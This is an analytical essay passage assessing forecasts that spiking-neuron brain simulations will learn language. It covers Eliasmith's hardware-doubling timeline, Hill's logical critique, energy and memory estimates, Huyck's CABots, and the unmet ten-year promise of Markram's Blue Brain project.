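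Huyck adds that nobody really knows how to take advantage of those neurons. This seems a more serious problem for the forecast than the shortage of chips. In Eliasmith's survey, too, some systems demonstrated size and others demonstrated learning. The Neurogrid chip at Stanford had simulated up to a million neurons, while a chip from ETH Zürich could learn as it ran. Qualcomm used rewards to teach a robot to visit only white boxes, but it did so on a simulation of a chip that didn't yet exist. IBM had simulated up to 500 billion neurons, about five times as many as a human brain has, to test the design of its TrueNorth chip.

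Spaun is a partial test of the claim that slow computers were the main constraint. It became about 750 times faster within five years but still uses no natural language. This doesn't refute Eliasmith, because he never presented Spaun as a language learner and the model still runs slower than real time. But if speed had been the only thing missing, Spaun's abilities should have improved more.

### Hill's objection and Eliasmith's answer

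The philosopher Daniela Hill wrote a commentary that questions the step from better hardware to a mind. As Hill argues in *Future Games*, if we treat Eliasmith's essay as a formal argument, it confuses what an artificial mind needs with what is enough to produce one. She reconstructs his reasoning with three statements. $T$ means that we have sophisticated technology, $B$ that we have biologically inspired hardware, and $M$ that we can build brain-like models for artificial agents:

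$$\neg(T \to M), \qquad M \to (T \wedge B), \qquad \text{therefore } (T \wedge B) \to M$$

The conclusion that technology and the right hardware would be enough for such a model doesn't follow from the premises that technology alone isn't enough and that a model would require both. Those premises could be true even if we had the technology and the hardware but still couldn't build the model. For language, this would mean that the computers were ready on schedule but nobody knew what to run on them.

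Hill calls the reasoning circular, meaning that it assumes what it sets out to prove. In his reply, Eliasmith, in *Mind Games*, points out that her reconstruction contains a different mistake, since its conclusion simply doesn't follow from its premises. He is right about that, though, as he says himself, one fallacy is as embarrassing as the other. He then offers a valid version:

1. If we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, we can build an agent with a mind.
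2. We have good and improving theory, and will have the technology within fifty years.
3. Therefore we will be able to build such an agent within fifty years.

He adds that formal logic is the wrong way to judge his essay, because he was offering reasons to think the outcome likely, not a proof. Hill had already noted that he describes his own predictions as probably wrong, and said she formalised them to expose their background assumptions.

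Eliasmith's version of the argument is valid, so the dispute is over whether the theory is good enough. He has a reasonable case for some of what he wants to build, such as the control of a robot arm. The evidence is weaker for language, since NEMO has learned only concrete words and simple word order. A forecast for language needs its own version of the second premise, which the doubling of computer capacity can't support.

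Hill also objects that Eliasmith never says what would make an artificial mind convincing. She thinks we need a theoretical criterion, since behaviour can fool people. Eliasmith agrees that there may be more to having a mind than behaviour, but expects most people to judge machines by how natural their behaviour seems. This disagreement matters little for language learning, because researchers can give a simulation the same tests of words and grammar that they give to children without settling whether it has a mind.

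Hill's remark about money applies more directly. Eliasmith saw the billion-dollar brain projects in Europe and the United States as a reason for optimism. Hill replied that research needs money, but that spending a lot of it might not produce real progress.

### Electricity and unsolved algorithms

Eliasmith listed several problems that could delay his timeline, including electricity use. He thought ordinary digital computers might be able to simulate enough neurons but would use more power than anyone could afford even in fifty years, so neuromorphic hardware would have to replace them.

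In the University of Manchester's *The man who is building a brain*, Furber says that a full-scale model of the human brain would fill an aircraft hangar and use tens of megawatts, while a brain runs on 20 to 25 watts. He also says nobody will be building a "walking, talking" android any time soon.

Measurements on newer processors suggest a somewhat lower figure. At the 13 nanojoules per synaptic event that Schöfmann and colleagues measured, a brain with 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> events per second would use

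$$13 \times 10^{-9} \times (10^{14} \text{ to } 10^{15}) \approx 1.3 \text{ to } 13 \text{ megawatts}$$

for the processors alone. That is expensive, but existing supercomputers use similar amounts. A billion cortical neurons would use about a hundredth of that, so power is a weak objection to a small simulation built for language. It becomes stronger if the neurons need much more detail, or if laboratories rely on adding chips, since a machine with 1,000 times as many chips of the same kind uses 1,000 times as much electricity.

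Simon Thorpe, a research director at the French national research agency CNRS, is much more optimistic. The notes to *The terabrain is near*, a London Futurists interview with him, give 500 petaflops (5×10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s) as the computing power needed to model a brain in the standard way. Thorpe wants to use networks in which very few neurons fire at any moment, as in the brain, so the computer can ignore the rest. The notes mention a millionfold cut in power and the expectation of running an entire human brain on a Mac Studio desktop computer.

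Sparse firing saves a great deal of computing, but the network must still store what it has learned. Even at one bit per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take 12.5 terabytes, about 100 times the memory of the Mac Studio model in question. Thorpe's plan can work only if most synapses don't have to be stored individually. That may be true of a brain, but nobody has shown it for a network that learns language.

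Eliasmith thought the weakest part of his forecast was that it expected researchers to solve difficult problems of algorithms and integration. Methods that combine vision, movement and reasoning in a small model might not work in a large one, and he expected to find out only by trying. He worried less about missing biology. The brain's glial cells might perform important computations, or learning might depend on details of how cells read their genes, but he doubted it. He also named robots' movements and sense of touch as weaknesses. These matter for a machine with human physical abilities, but a language learner could use a simulated body.

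### Unknown wiring and learning rules

A wiring diagram may explain little about how an animal behaves. The host of Voices in AI asked Eliasmith why nobody had reproduced the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*. Eliasmith answered that researchers know which neurons connect but not how strong each connection is, and that simulations may give the worm the wrong inputs and surroundings. When people connect all the cells in a simulation and run it, it doesn't seem to do anything. He suggested that the worm might be a poor guide to large brains, since its individual neurons may not matter in the same way. He also suggested that engineers can already imitate much of its behaviour by other means.

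That is a fair defence of building models by function. It also means that the builders must supply the function themselves, since copying the anatomy won't provide it. *CABots and Other Neural Agents* (Huyck and Mitchell, 2018) describes how this is done in CABots, agents that operate in a virtual world, take typed commands and do all their processing with simulated neurons. Their basic unit is a group of perhaps five neurons, each connected to the other four. Once all five have fired, they keep one another firing, so the group works as a switch that stays on.

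Huyck and Mitchell join such switches into a network that moves from one state to the next as each word of a command arrives. One agent follows five commands: turn left, turn right, move forward, stop, and move to the box. For the last, a visual network detects whether a blue box is to the left, to the right or straight ahead, and the agent steers towards it. This spiking network acts on language in a closed loop with its surroundings, which is more than most brain simulations do, but it has not learned the language, because its builders wired it to respond to the commands.

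Huyck and Mitchell think copying the human model is probably the best route to a machine that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person in an open conversation by text. But they say nobody can simply copy the brain's wiring, because the wiring, the right neuron model and the network's dynamics are all uncertain. In *Language Development from a Neuro-Computational Perspective*, Huyck writes that he would like to build a full neural simulation of language development but that researchers aren't "even close". He notes that scientists understand the neural basis of language less well than that of vision.

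Huyck writes in Middlesex University's *Going from Neurons to Whole Brains* that there is no particular reason why people can't simulate a whole brain now, if the neurons are simple and the simulation doesn't have to run in real time. But he says such a brain "doesn't really do much". He would rather build agents with up to a billion neurons that act in real time, though he says learning doesn't yet work very well even in these agents.

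This is strong testimony because Huyck favours the approach. In Middlesex University's *Future Work*, he still recommends an agent made of neurons that learns over years, possibly simulated ones. He calls this "a big ask" and hopes a large company will take it up. But he doesn't say in his slides what is missing, and a better learning rule could appear at any time. Success could therefore come earlier or later than forecast, so the definite date given by a doubling rule appears more precise than it is.

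### Markram's ten years

The best-known ten-year forecast came from Henry Markram, who directed the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. By 2009 the project had simulated parts of a rat brain. That year he told a TED conference in Oxford that a simulated human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years", as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain ’10 years away’*. He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk, so he was promising, perhaps half in jest, a simulated brain that could use language.

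Ten years later, an article in Orbiter concluded that Markram "did not succeed." According to the article, the European Commission awarded 1 billion euros in 2013 to the Human Brain Project, which he initiated. A booklet by the Human Brain Project gives a smaller total of 607 million euros for 2013 to 2023, including contributions from partners, and counts more than 500 researchers and 2,500 publications. The money paid for plenty of research and shared computing tools, but it didn't produce the brain Markram had promised, which supports Hill's point.

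Part of the failure was predictable from arithmetic. Markram wanted detailed neurons. The mouse cortex simulation of 2025 had almost ten million neurons of that kind and a slowdown of 32. Reaching 86 billion neurons in real time would take about another 5.4 orders of magnitude:

$$\log_{10}\frac{86 \times 10^{9}}{10^{7}} + \log_{10} 32 \approx 3.9 + 1.5 = 5.4$$

At Eliasmith's rate, that would take 27 years, until about 2052. The date might be somewhat earlier because many cells in the cerebellum are simpler than cortical ones, but 2019 was never realistic.

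The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a billion simple neurons will run in real time by the late 2030s, because that requires far less computing. It is more relevant to the belief that a simulation will start to think or speak once it is large enough. Feng and colleagues reached Markram's number of neurons in 2026 with simpler cells, and their simulation doesn't talk. But it also had no way to learn, so the result doesn't show what a network of that size could do with a good learning rule.

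The film-maker Noah Hutton followed Markram's project for the documentary *In Silico*. In Brain Inspired's *BI 147 Noah Hutton*, he discusses whether the ten-year promise was salesmanship or a poor estimate. He also touches on a criticism he kept hearing, that the promise was crazy from the start. A researcher who needs funding has a reason to choose a date close enough to be exciting, and ten years is also long enough to postpone any test of the forecast. This is a reason to judge a forecast by its assumptions rather than by the forecaster's standing.

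A year before Markram's talk, Medical Xpress (2008) reported a more modest plan for language. Psychologists and computer scientists at Manchester, Furber's university, had £940,000 for a five-year project called Chatter Box. They wanted to model the part of the brain that controls speech and language, on a computer up to 1,000 times more powerful than a standard PC, to understand what goes wrong after a stroke or an injury. Such a project could succeed without supporting the forecast, because its model would not have to learn language as a child does.

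Forecasts about AI have missed in other ways too. Eliasmith recalls that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, and few people thought the winning program, Deep Blue, explained much about human thinking, because it relied on brute-force search.

Sceptics have also been wrong. Huyck and Mitchell wrote in 2018 that a machine of any kind was unlikely to pass the Turing test within a decade. Their example of a question that no system could answer by looking it up was "Are crocodiles good at running the steeplechase?" Ordinary chatbots now answer such questions easily and hold open-ended conversations. As with chess, this success came from systems that don't simulate spiking neurons. Huyck and Mitchell's doubts still hold for agents made of spiking neurons, though their decade doesn't end until 2028.

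### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who want to emulate brains now give longer timelines than Markram did. The Allen Institute's May 2026 overview gives three to eight years for a working fly emulation and a few decades for a human one. Eliasmith's rule gives a similar answer. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly's, and under the rule that gap would take 29 years to close. If a fly emulation arrives between 2029 and 2034, a human one would follow between about 2058 and 2063.

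The agreement may be partly luck, since an emulation also requires a map of a brain's wiring, which faster computers alone can't provide. A simulation that learns as a child does could do without this map, so it might come earlier than a human emulation. But it might also come later, because it needs a learning rule that nobody has found yet, whereas a map of an adult brain would already contain the results of learning.

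Plans for larger simulations are nearer-term. Future Timeline (2026) describes work at the Jülich Research Centre, which hosts the JUPITER supercomputer, as turning brain-scale simulation from a distant hope into a realistic engineering problem. The uses it lists are to study how memories form and fade, how learning changes neural circuits and why some activity patterns lead to epilepsy, and to run early tests of new medicines. A simulation could serve several of these purposes without understanding language.
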